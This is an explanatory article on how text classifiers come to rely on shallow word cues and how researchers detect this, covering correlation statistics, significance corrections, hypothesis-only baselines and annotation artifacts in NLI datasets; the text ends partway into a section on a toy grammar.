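# Testing whether a text classifier relies on shallow word cues: correlational tests, behavioural tests and evaluation on new data

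## What can an accuracy score hide about a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Email filters label messages as spam or legitimate, moderation software labels comments as toxic or harmless, and shops use classifiers to sort reviews into positive and negative. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. Accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but two classifiers can have the same accuracy for very different reasons. One might rely on words that happen to occur with a label in the collected data but have little to do with the task. Researchers have methods for finding these words, testing whether a classifier depends on them, and measuring how it performs on text from other sources.

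### How a classifier learns from labelled examples

A text classifier is trained on texts that each have a gold label, the label that the dataset treats as correct. Wang and Culotta (2020) illustrate the process in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* with one of the simplest designs. The classifier has a numerical weight for every word in its vocabulary. Given a film review, it multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word occurs, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a probability that the review is positive with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the probabilities move away from the gold labels.

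A word receives a large positive weight if that weight helps to reproduce the gold labels, whatever the word means. On a set of film reviews, Wang and Culotta obtained large positive weights for "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also for "spielberg", since many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews. The name of Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than the word "failure". Each of these words is a cue, a surface property of a text that may correlate with a label. A text's length or line breaks can also be cues.

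Many of the experiments in this field use two larger models, BERT and RoBERTa. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a neural network that first learns general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's basic design and trained it for longer on about ten times as much text. Both models are old for the field, but classifiers of this type still do well on routine work. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared them with two general-purpose chat models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four standard datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries. The fine-tuned classifiers matched or beat the chat models and answered faster and at lower cost, though stronger chat models have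 appeared since. Fine-tuning a network like BERT is far more elaborate than weighting single words, but both kinds of training aim to bring the outputs closer to the gold labels.

### Why a random split preserves the cues

Before training, developers set aside part of the labelled data, normally chosen at random, as a test set. They use it to catch overfitting, where a classifier reproduces the labels of its training texts but fails on new ones. A random split works well for this, but the test set then shares the regularities of the whole collection. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reviews mention Spielberg, and 160 of those are positive. A random fifth of the collection will contain about 40 of the reviews that mention him, and about 32 of those will be positive. The name therefore goes with a positive label about four times in five in both the training and test sets, so relying on it will raise a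 classifier's test score.

In their review of the field, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) write the condition as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the text and Y its label. If the training and test data have the same joint distribution of texts and labels, they also have the same word-label correlation for every word. This correlation is the degree to which examples containing the word carry one label more often than chance predicts. Test data that satisfy the equation are in-distribution, while data from a different source, for which the equation fails, are out-of-distribution (OOD).

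Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the problem, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same correlations. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many such correlations.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues grouped a wide range of failures under the name shortcut learning. A shortcut, or shallow heuristic, is a decision rule that uses a cue to do well on the training data without carrying out the intended task. As a demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other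 positions, it did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their form.

At least three rules solve the original problem: judge by shape, judge by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three give correct answers on pictures from the original source, so the score on those pictures can't show which rule the network follows. Geirhos and colleagues group decision rules into nested sets. Only some possible rules fit the training data, fewer also work on new in-distribution data, and fewer still keep working when the data change in ways that people would consider irrelevant. An ordinary test set eliminates rules that fit only the training examples, but it doesn't distinguish shortcuts from the intended rule.

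Training does little to push a network beyond a shortcut. The people who set the task want the network to use shape rather than position, but nothing in the star and moon pictures indicates that preference. Geirhos and colleagues add that the most common loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

Text allows many similar shortcuts. Du and colleagues list classifiers that choose "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears, and reading-comprehension systems that look for a passage sharing words with the question. A system can also learn the position of the answer if it is always in the same sentence of the training passages, or rely on the style of a text. Their review concentrates on models with fewer than a billion parameters, so its findings apply most directly to networks of BERT's generation.

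### Two classifiers with the same score

An example shows how much an overall accuracy score can hide. Suppose that each of 1,000 test reviews names one of two directors, one of whom usually gets praise and the other criticism. The director's name agrees with the gold label in 900 reviews and disagrees in 100. Those 100 are counter-evidence examples, which contain the cue but have a different gold label from the one it suggests.

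Classifier A uses only the director's name. It gets all 900 agreeing reviews right and all 100 counter-evidence examples wrong. Classifier B uses only the rest of the review. It gets 810 of the 900 agreeing reviews and 90 of the 100 counter-evidence examples right. Both have an aggregate accuracy of 90%.

Suppose the share of reviews in which the name agrees with the gold label changes to q, but each classifier's accuracy on agreeing reviews and on counter-evidence examples stays the same. A classifier's aggregate accuracy is then q × (accuracy on agreeing reviews) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on counter-evidence examples). This makes A's aggregate accuracy q, while B's stays at 0.9.

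| Share of reviews where the cue agrees with the gold label | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |

The top row matters when choosing a classifier by its test score, because a classifier that follows the cue will score higher than a better reader whenever the cue is right more often. Real classifiers also tend to fall between the two extremes. Any pair of counts that adds up to 900 gives the same 90%, from 900 and 0 to 800 and 100, so the total doesn't show how much a classifier relies on the name, if at all.

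Wang and Culotta measured this trade-off by removing suspect words, such as names, from a sentiment classifier's vocabulary step by step. They scored the classifier separately on reviews where those words suggested the correct label and reviews where they suggested the wrong one. For film reviews, the score rose by up to 20 points on a 100-point scale where the words were misleading and fell by about 20 where they were helpful. Because the second group was larger, the combined score fell, and a developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the change made the classifier worse.

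### The tasks and datasets

The examples so far come from sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. The experiments repeatedly use two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2 (the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank).

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels for how they relate. Entailment means that the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is true, contradiction means that it is definitely false, and neutral means that it could be either. To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed about 2,500 online workers photo captions as premises and asked them to write one hypothesis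 for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs. Four other workers judged each pair in the test set, and a label became the gold label if at least three of the five people, including the writer, had chosen it.

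The workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence, so their habits of phrasing could differ from label to label, and researchers later found that they did. The results table in the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists a simple classifier that scored 50.4% using only general measurements, such as sentence length and the overlap between the two sentences. With added features for particular words and word pairs, it reached 78.2%. Always choosing the most common label would give about 34%. Some of the gain from the added features is surely legitimate, since "sleeping" in a hypothesis does conflict with a premise about a man inspecting a uniform, but the score alone does not separate such evidence from habits of phrasing.

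SNLI's premises all describe photographs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) to cover more of the language, and describe it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations and government reports. The training set uses five of the genres. A "matched" test set uses the same five, and a "mismatched" test set uses the other five. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres by the same method, so the mismatched set changes the subject and style of the premises, but its hypotheses may still reflect the same writing habits.

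Toxicity detection is the task of deciding whether a comment is abusive or likely to drive others out of a discussion. Much of the research uses comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that closed in 2017 and released its archive. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), at least ten people rated the toxicity of each comment, and about 8% of the comments count as toxic. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would be right about 92% of the time. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes in data, includes a version that records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Insults often target these groups, so a classifier can learn to treat any mention of them as a sign of toxicity.

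In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT on the WILDS version and measured an aggregate accuracy of 92.6%. They also computed accuracy within 16 groups, one for each combination of an identity and a gold label, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. The worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the 16, was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa. A gap of more than 30 points shows that the errors are concentrated in some groups, but not why, since some groups of comments may be harder to judge than others.

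### Does the data contain a cue, does the classifier use it, and does that cause errors?

To explain such a gap, an investigator has to answer these three questions separately, because each requires a different kind of evidence and a "yes" to one does not imply a "yes" to the next.

Counting how often a word appears with each label can show whether a dataset contains a cue, without using a classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction" in MNLI, which means that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high among pairs with the word as among pairs without it. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are.

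Finding out whether a classifier uses the cue requires examining its outputs. A correlational test compares the classifier's predictions with the cues in existing, unedited examples. The counter-evidence examples are the most informative, because a classifier that relies on "never" will predict contradiction too often even where the gold label is something else. This pattern can still have another cause, since texts that share a word often share other properties. In a behavioural test, the investigator writes new inputs or edits existing ones and checks whether the classifier's outputs are as expected. For example, the investigator may remove the cue from a text without changing the correct label.

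Ravuru and Srivastava's results show that counting how often a pattern occurs with a label cannot replace testing the classifier itself. They selected ten patterns that correlated with labels in MNLI, had a language model edit each pattern out of a sample of sentence pairs, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though its odds ratio with its label was 10.01. The findings that a model relied on a pattern are somewhat less certain than the findings that it did not, because the edits removed all the patterns in an example together, so the measured drop may overstate a single pattern's effect.

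Errors in deployment depend on how reliable the cue is in the texts the classifier will be used on, which neither the dataset nor the classifier determines. Estimating these errors requires labelled data from the place of use or, if that isn't available, from several other sources, with accuracy broken down by group. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned a shortcut that worked at the original hospitals, which was to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combine this with how common pneumonia was there.

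If a classifier uses a cue that stays reliable, its overall accuracy will hold up in deployment, but its errors will consistently fall on the same kinds of text, such as harmless comments that mention a particular religion. A drop in accuracy on new data does not prove that a shortcut caused it, because the new texts may contain unfamiliar vocabulary or their labellers may have applied a different standard. An investigator who suspects a cue still has to test the classifier for it directly.

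## How do you find the words that predict a label in the data?

To find cues, an investigator counts the texts in the dataset that contain each word and works out what share of them has each label. If three labels are equally common and a word is unrelated to them, each share should be close to one third. Thousands of words will have shares that differ from one third, and ranking them is hard because the size of the difference isn't enough to go on. A word that appears in only two texts can easily have a share of 100% by chance, whereas a share of 36% can be strong evidence of a link to the label if the word appears in 10,000 texts.

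### Four measures of word-label correlation

Write p(l|w) for the share of texts containing the word w that have the label l, and p(l) for the share of all texts with that label. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of their ratio:

PMI(w, l) = log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used PMI to list the words most typical of each label in SNLI and MNLI.

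Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by p(w, l), the share of all word occurrences in the dataset that are w under the label l. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) used LMI to find phrases that were both common and closely tied to a label in FEVER, a dataset in which a classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. "Did not" had the highest LMI for "refutes", and 83% of its occurrences were under that label.

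A third measure, the odds ratio, is the odds of the label in texts with the word divided by the odds in texts without it. It is 1 if the two odds are equal.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a standard significance test instead. Its z-statistic (unrelated to the total z in the word-weight classifier) is

z = (p̂ − p0) / √( p0(1 − p0) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the observed share of those occurrences with the label, and p0 is the share expected if the word and the label are unrelated. The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between p̂ and p0 by chance alone.

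Suppose a dataset has three equally common labels, so p0 is 1/3. "Zebra" occurs twice, both times in a contradiction. "Garden" occurs 400 times, 40% of them in contradictions, and "with" occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them in contradictions. For "garden", z = 0.0667 / 0.0236, or about 2.8. For "with", z = 0.0267 / 0.0047, or about 5.7. The table uses natural logarithms and shows LMI multiplied by the total number of word occurrences, which makes the values easier to read without changing the ranking.

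| Word | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | LMI (scaled) | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 2 | 100% | 1.10 | 2 | infinite | 2.0 |
| garden | 400 | 40% | 0.18 | 29 | 1.33 | 2.8 |
| with | 10,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 277 | 1.13 | 5.7 |

PMI and the odds ratio put "zebra" first and "with" last, while LMI and z reverse the order. PMI reaches its maximum, log 3, whenever all of a word's occurrences have the same label, and rare words often reach it by chance. A word that is unrelated to the labels and occurs three times has a 1 in 9 chance of having the same label each time. If a dataset contains 9,000 such words, about 1,000 will tie for the highest possible PMI. The z-statistic avoids this because the standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so a small deviation in a very frequent word can outrank a large deviation in a rare one.

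To deal with rare words, Gururangan and colleagues smoothed the raw counts by adding 100 to each before calculating PMI. If "zebra" gets 100 extra occurrences under each label, contradictions account for 102 of its 302 occurrences, or 34%, and its PMI drops almost to zero. Smoothing removes rare words that reached the top of the list by chance, but "with" still ranks below "garden", so a PMI list still misses frequent words with small deviations.

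PMI and the odds ratio usually rank words in nearly the same order. *Correlation-Based Method for Sentiment Classification* (Hamdan, 2016) compared how ten such measures ranked words in labelled tweets, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau was 0.99 for PMI and the logarithm of the odds ratio, and 0.87 for PMI and a slightly different version of the z-statistic.

Counts from SNLI show how much the choice matters on real data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) lists the two-word phrases with the highest LMI for contradiction. The PMI and z values below are calculated from the published counts and rounded shares.

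| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI | LMI (scaled) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 1.10 | 1,962 | 60 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 0.95 | 3,097 | 68 |
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 0.23 | 3,269 | 33 |
| man is | 56,721 | 36% | 0.08 | 1,472 | 13 |

"In the" has the highest LMI of any phrase. Román Jaimes regards this as noise and replaces the frequency in the formula with its logarithm, which moves "nobody is" to the top. But "in the" has a z-statistic of 33, which rules out chance as the explanation for its correlation with contradiction. The correlation is still weak, since a classifier that chose contradiction for every hypothesis containing "in the" would be wrong 58% of the time. Smoothed PMI and the logarithmic version of LMI are good for finding a few words that could serve as rules on their own. The z-statistic is better for finding every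 word whose correlation is too large to be chance, including those that could only affect a classifier in combination.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, explain why it is a mistake to delete common words before counting to get rid of phrases like "in the". They compared the words that Democrats and Republicans used in US Senate speeches on abortion. Ranking words by the simple difference between the parties' rates of use put "to" and "the" near the top, because chance variation in that difference is greatest for frequent words. Deleting a standard list of common words would also have removed "her", which matters in a debate on abortion, and left in "Senate", which is merely frequent. In NLI, such a list could easily remove "no" and "not".

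### Correcting for thousands of tests

A z of 2.8 would be good evidence that a single word chosen in advance is related to the label, because an unrelated word reaches that value by chance only about once in 430 tries. But an investigator who tests 28,000 words, roughly the vocabulary of SNLI, should expect about 65 unrelated words to reach 2.8 by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. At a level of 0.01 with 28,000 words, each word needs a p-value of at most 0.01/28,000, or about 0.00000036, which corresponds to a z of about 4.96. "With" passes but "garden" does not. Counting a separate test for each word with each of the three labels would be stricter, giving 84,000 tests and a z threshold of about 5.17, which "with" also passes.

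The share a word needs depends heavily on how often it occurs. At the 4.96 threshold, it is 57% for a word with 100 occurrences, 45% for one with 400, and 35.7% for one with 10,000. Below 13 occurrences, no word can pass, even if all its occurrences have the same label. (The z formula is an approximation that works poorly for such small numbers, and an exact calculation puts the minimum at 14.)

With the Bonferroni correction, the chance of flagging even one unrelated word is at most 1%, but the test misses many real but modest correlations. A less strict choice is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of unrelated words among those flagged. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, first computes each word's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a z at least as high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest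 k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q / 28,000, where q is the tolerated false discovery rate, and flags the first k words.

For "garden", the p-value is about 0.0023. With q at 5%, the procedure flags the word if about 1,300 or more words in the vocabulary have p-values at least that small. Whether a word passes therefore depends on how many others show strong correlations, while the Bonferroni threshold is the same for every dataset with that vocabulary size. False discovery rate control suits an investigator compiling a list of candidates to test on a classifier, because a false alarm wastes only one test. The Bonferroni correction is safer for a published claim about a particular word.

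Both corrections rely on p-values that treat a word's occurrences as independent, an assumption that often fails in crowdsourced data. If one worker uses "garden" in fifty contradictions, those occurrences are closer to one observation of that worker's habits than to fifty independent observations. A word with a z of 60 would remain significant after any reasonable allowance for this, but one with a z of 5 might not. Checking the list on separate data helps. In FEVER, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were under "refutes" in the training set, and 90% were in the development set, a separate portion that developers use for checking. By contrast, in *Fool Me Twice* (2021), a dataset of claims that people wrote while playing a game, the top-ten lists of give-away phrases for the training and development sets had no phrases in common.

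### How biased data collection creates a correlation

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show how a dataset can contain a correlation between a word and a label even when the task has none. The model has two labels, and a given word appears equally often with each in an unbiased source. A person draws an example from this source. If it pairs the word with the "wrong" label, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. For instance, someone collecting film reviews might pass over many of the negative ones that contain "amazing".

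Take 200 drawn examples that contain "amazing", 100 positive and 100 negative. The person keeps all the positive ones and 100 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive examples among those kept is therefore

p = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

Replacement examples go through the same process, so they don't change this share. It is 50% when r is 0, 52.6% when r is 0.1, 66.7% when r is 0.5, and 100% when r is 1.

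In a dataset with n examples that contain the word, the observed share p̂ varies around p with the usual variance of a proportion:

p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

Gardner and colleagues square the factor (1 − r)/(2 − r)² in their printed formula. This appears to be a mistake, because the squared factor is 1/16 when there is no bias, while their own test uses 1/4. Their conclusion does not depend on the squaring.

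Collecting more examples by the same process reduces the variance of p̂ but not the bias. As n grows, p̂ converges to 1/(2 − r), which is above one half whenever r is above zero, so the bias becomes easier to detect. The expected z is √n × r/(2 − r). If the person rejects one in ten of the mismatched examples, it is about 1.7 with 1,000 occurrences, 5.3 with 10,000 and 16.6 with 100,000.

When Gardner and colleagues repeated their test on a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words crossed the threshold than in the full dataset. The sample came from the same biased process, but its smaller size meant there was less evidence of the bias for the test to detect.

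Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough approximation of what writers produce, not as an account of what goes on in their minds. They also use it to consider whether hiring more people would help. If each person has different biases, these will tend to cancel out, but biases that everyone shares will not. Written instructions are an obvious source of shared biases, since all the workers read the same ones.

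### What the test found in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI with p0 set to 1/3 and the Bonferroni threshold for 28,000 words. Very many words crossed the threshold, far more than PMI would have picked out. When the labels are balanced, a PMI cut-off requires the same share of a word's occurrences to have a given label, however often the word occurs. It therefore picks out words like "nobody", which almost always appears in contradictions, but misses common words that lean slightly towards a label.

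Among these common words, "for" and "to" had the two highest z values for neutral, while "there" had the highest for entailment and "near" the fifth highest. Someone reading through the dataset probably wouldn't suspect them. Gardner and colleagues also argue that a classifier that understands language should not rely on any single word. That is a claim about the task, and counting words can't settle it.

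Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) published z values for SNLI in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, counting words in premises and hypotheses separately. In hypotheses, "outside" had a z value of 102 for entailment, "sleeping" 93 for contradiction, "nobody" 68 for contradiction and "tall" 53 for neutral. Separate counts make these cues easier to see. Each premise is a caption with one hypothesis per label, so its words occur about equally often with all three labels, and including them in the count pulls each word's label shares towards one third.

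The same formula works for any property that a text either has or lacks. Wu and colleagues obtained 123 for entailment among hypotheses that shared more than 80% of their words with the premise, which is higher than for any single word. The highest values, between 422 and 436, came from the predictions of a BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses. These figures are somewhat inflated because Wu and colleagues trained the classifier on the same dataset, but they suggest how much information about the label the hypotheses contain in total.

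### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that sees only part of each input, with something that should be essential left out. In NLI, the label describes how a premise and a hypothesis relate, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict it. "A man is sleeping" could be entailed, contradicted or neither, depending on the premise. If a classifier trained only on hypotheses does better than always choosing the most common label, the hypotheses must contain information about the labels.

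In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on the hypotheses and labels from each training set and never showed it a premise. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against about 35% for the most common label. The score barely fell on the mismatched set, whose genres are not in the training data, so most of what the classifier had learned from the hypotheses carried over to new genres.

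Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets. On six of them, the network did better than always choosing the most common label. The table shows six of the ten datasets, with accuracy on the test set for all but MNLI, which uses the matched development set.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
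|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI | crowd workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | a program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | science exam questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | a program replaced pronouns | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The network's gains over always guessing the most common label were largest on the two crowd-written datasets, SNLI and MNLI. Datasets built in other ways also contained clues to the label. On SPR, the network even beat the best published result, 80.6%, for a system given both sentences.

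The gains did not all have the same cause. The hypotheses in SPR are statements such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", and anyone can judge most of them without a premise. A classifier that gets them right is using knowledge about the world, which is hard to call a flaw. In FN+, another of the ten datasets, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and some of the results were ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues examined 200 sentences by hand and found that 88% of the hypotheses the network had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed. Few common words in FN+ were strongly linked to a label, so a word list would have given little hint that grammaticality was a cue. A partial-input baseline can pick up cues of any form, but it gives only an overall score, so someone still has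 to work out what the cues are.

The method applies wherever an input has parts. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER claims without the evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for always predicting the most common label. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks that ask a language model to find the step at which an AI agent made a mistake. Doing this properly requires comparing steps, but they trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation. It picked the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another, using only the agent's written reasoning.

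### How annotators' habits become cues

The cues in SNLI seem to be by-products of workers writing many sentences quickly. Gururangan and colleagues traced most of the words at the top of their lists to a few simple strategies. To write an entailed sentence, workers made the caption vaguer: a dog became an "animal", a guitar an "instrument", and an exact number "some" or "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a detail that the caption left open, such as "tall" or "sad", or a reason for what someone was doing. For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the person was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. "Cat" was also typical of contradictions, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

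These strategies also affected the length of the hypotheses. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words, counting punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis was also in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

The instructions probably encouraged some of these patterns. Their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest cues for entailment. Their neutral example included a purpose clause, "to catch a stick", and such clauses became typical of neutral hypotheses. The same examples could help explain why "there" and "to" rank so high in the later significance test.

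Workers also differ in how many shortcuts they take. For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 people write a total of 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages. They recorded signs of low effort, such as little time spent, few keystrokes and text copied from the passage. These signs correlated with the workers' scores on a psychological test of the tendency to give quick, intuitive answers. Models that saw only part of the input and models built to exploit known cues did better on questions from workers who showed the most signs of low effort.

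More skilled writers may leave fewer cues. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, contains hypotheses written by lay people and by experts. PMI values were generally higher in the lay-written part. In the reported comparison, all of the top three words in that part were negations, compared with one of the top three in the expert-written part.

Replacing the workers with language models did not help in the one careful comparison available, which used models from 2023. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions SNLI's workers had received and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 72% on the human-written ones, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. The phrase "swimming in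 a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions.

The models' cues also resembled the human ones. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, higher than on new human-written sentences. This may be because the models had the same instructions as the human writers, and those instructions contained many of the give-away words.

### What these methods can miss

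A dataset can contain cues even if a partial-input baseline scores low on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with an artificial version of SNLI. Each premise contains one code word and each hypothesis another, and the pair determines the label. Each code word on its own appears equally often with all three labels, so it has a PMI of zero, and a classifier given only the premise or only the hypothesis can't use it to predict the label. A classifier given both sentences can score 100% from the code words alone.

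A partial-input baseline can also only find cues that were in its training data. The best hypothesis-only classifier for IndoNLI reached about 60% on the lay-written test set and did worse on the expert-written one. But it was trained only on lay-written examples, and the experts may have had different writing habits that were absent from those examples.

The larger limitation is that none of these methods tests the classifier that someone intends to use. Even a partial-input baseline is a separate classifier, trained without the information needed to do the task properly. Its success shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not whether a classifier with access to the full input uses it.

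Xu and Gao found a cue in one benchmark that some models relied on much more than others. In 310 of the 311 runs of the agent system ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, a side effect of how the benchmark's developers had inserted the errors. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then removed the cue by adding plausible reasoning to the later steps, leaving the error where it was. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not trained on the benchmark, lost 4 and 9 percentage points. Two smaller models that Xu and Gao had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99 points, from scores of almost 100%.

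## Which correlations should a classifier not use?

A significance test can flag many words in a dataset like SNLI, from "nobody" to "for", but it can't show which of them a classifier would be wrong to use. Researchers call a correlation spurious if they think a classifier should not rely on it. The term is narrower in statistics, where two things are spuriously correlated if neither causes the other and they go together by coincidence or because a third factor affects both.

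Few machine learning researchers use the statistical meaning of "spurious correlation". Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, researchers objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%), or was something a person would not use (18%). Some papers included more than one reason.

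These reasons can conflict. For example, the correlation between mentions of minority groups and toxicity may well hold on new data, but a classifier that uses it can still cause harm. The reasons are also incomplete, since no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset and, as Bell and Wang found, researchers rarely specify which new data they mean.

Even with a formal definition, someone may still have to decide which attributes are relevant to the task. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is associated with a label but "non-predictive" of it. But an associated attribute does help to predict the label within the dataset, so "non-predictive" has to mean something like "irrelevant to the task".

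### The claim that all single-word correlations are spurious

Gardner and colleagues, who proposed the z-statistic for finding cues, also proposed a definition that requires no judgement about individual words. They call a task a competency problem if

p(y | x_i) is the same for every label y, for every single feature x_i

where a feature is something simple, such as the presence of a word. With two labels, every word would appear with each label half the time. They argue that language understanding tasks are competency problems, which makes any correlation between a single word and a label spurious.

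Their reason is that context can reverse what a word contributes. "Amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but a reviewer can write that a film was far from amazing, or that it is amazing anyone paid to see it. A competent reader works out the sentiment from how the words combine. A classifier that relies on "amazing" alone has learned only how often reviewers use the word to praise or criticise a film.

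Gardner and colleagues accept that this fact is useful to someone who only wants to classify film reviews accurately. Their objection applies when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. They also admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a similarly broad definition, in which any attribute that changes the probability of a label is spuriously correlated with that label. However, they use this definition only to list candidates for testing.

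### A toy grammar of pizza and sushi reviews

The words "pizza" and "amazing" could both correlate with positive reviews, but the two correlations seem different in kind. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a small artificial language to make the difference precise. Every review in this language consists of a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious." The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

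A set of rules with fixed probabilities generates the reviews. One rule chooses the food and the sentiment together:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

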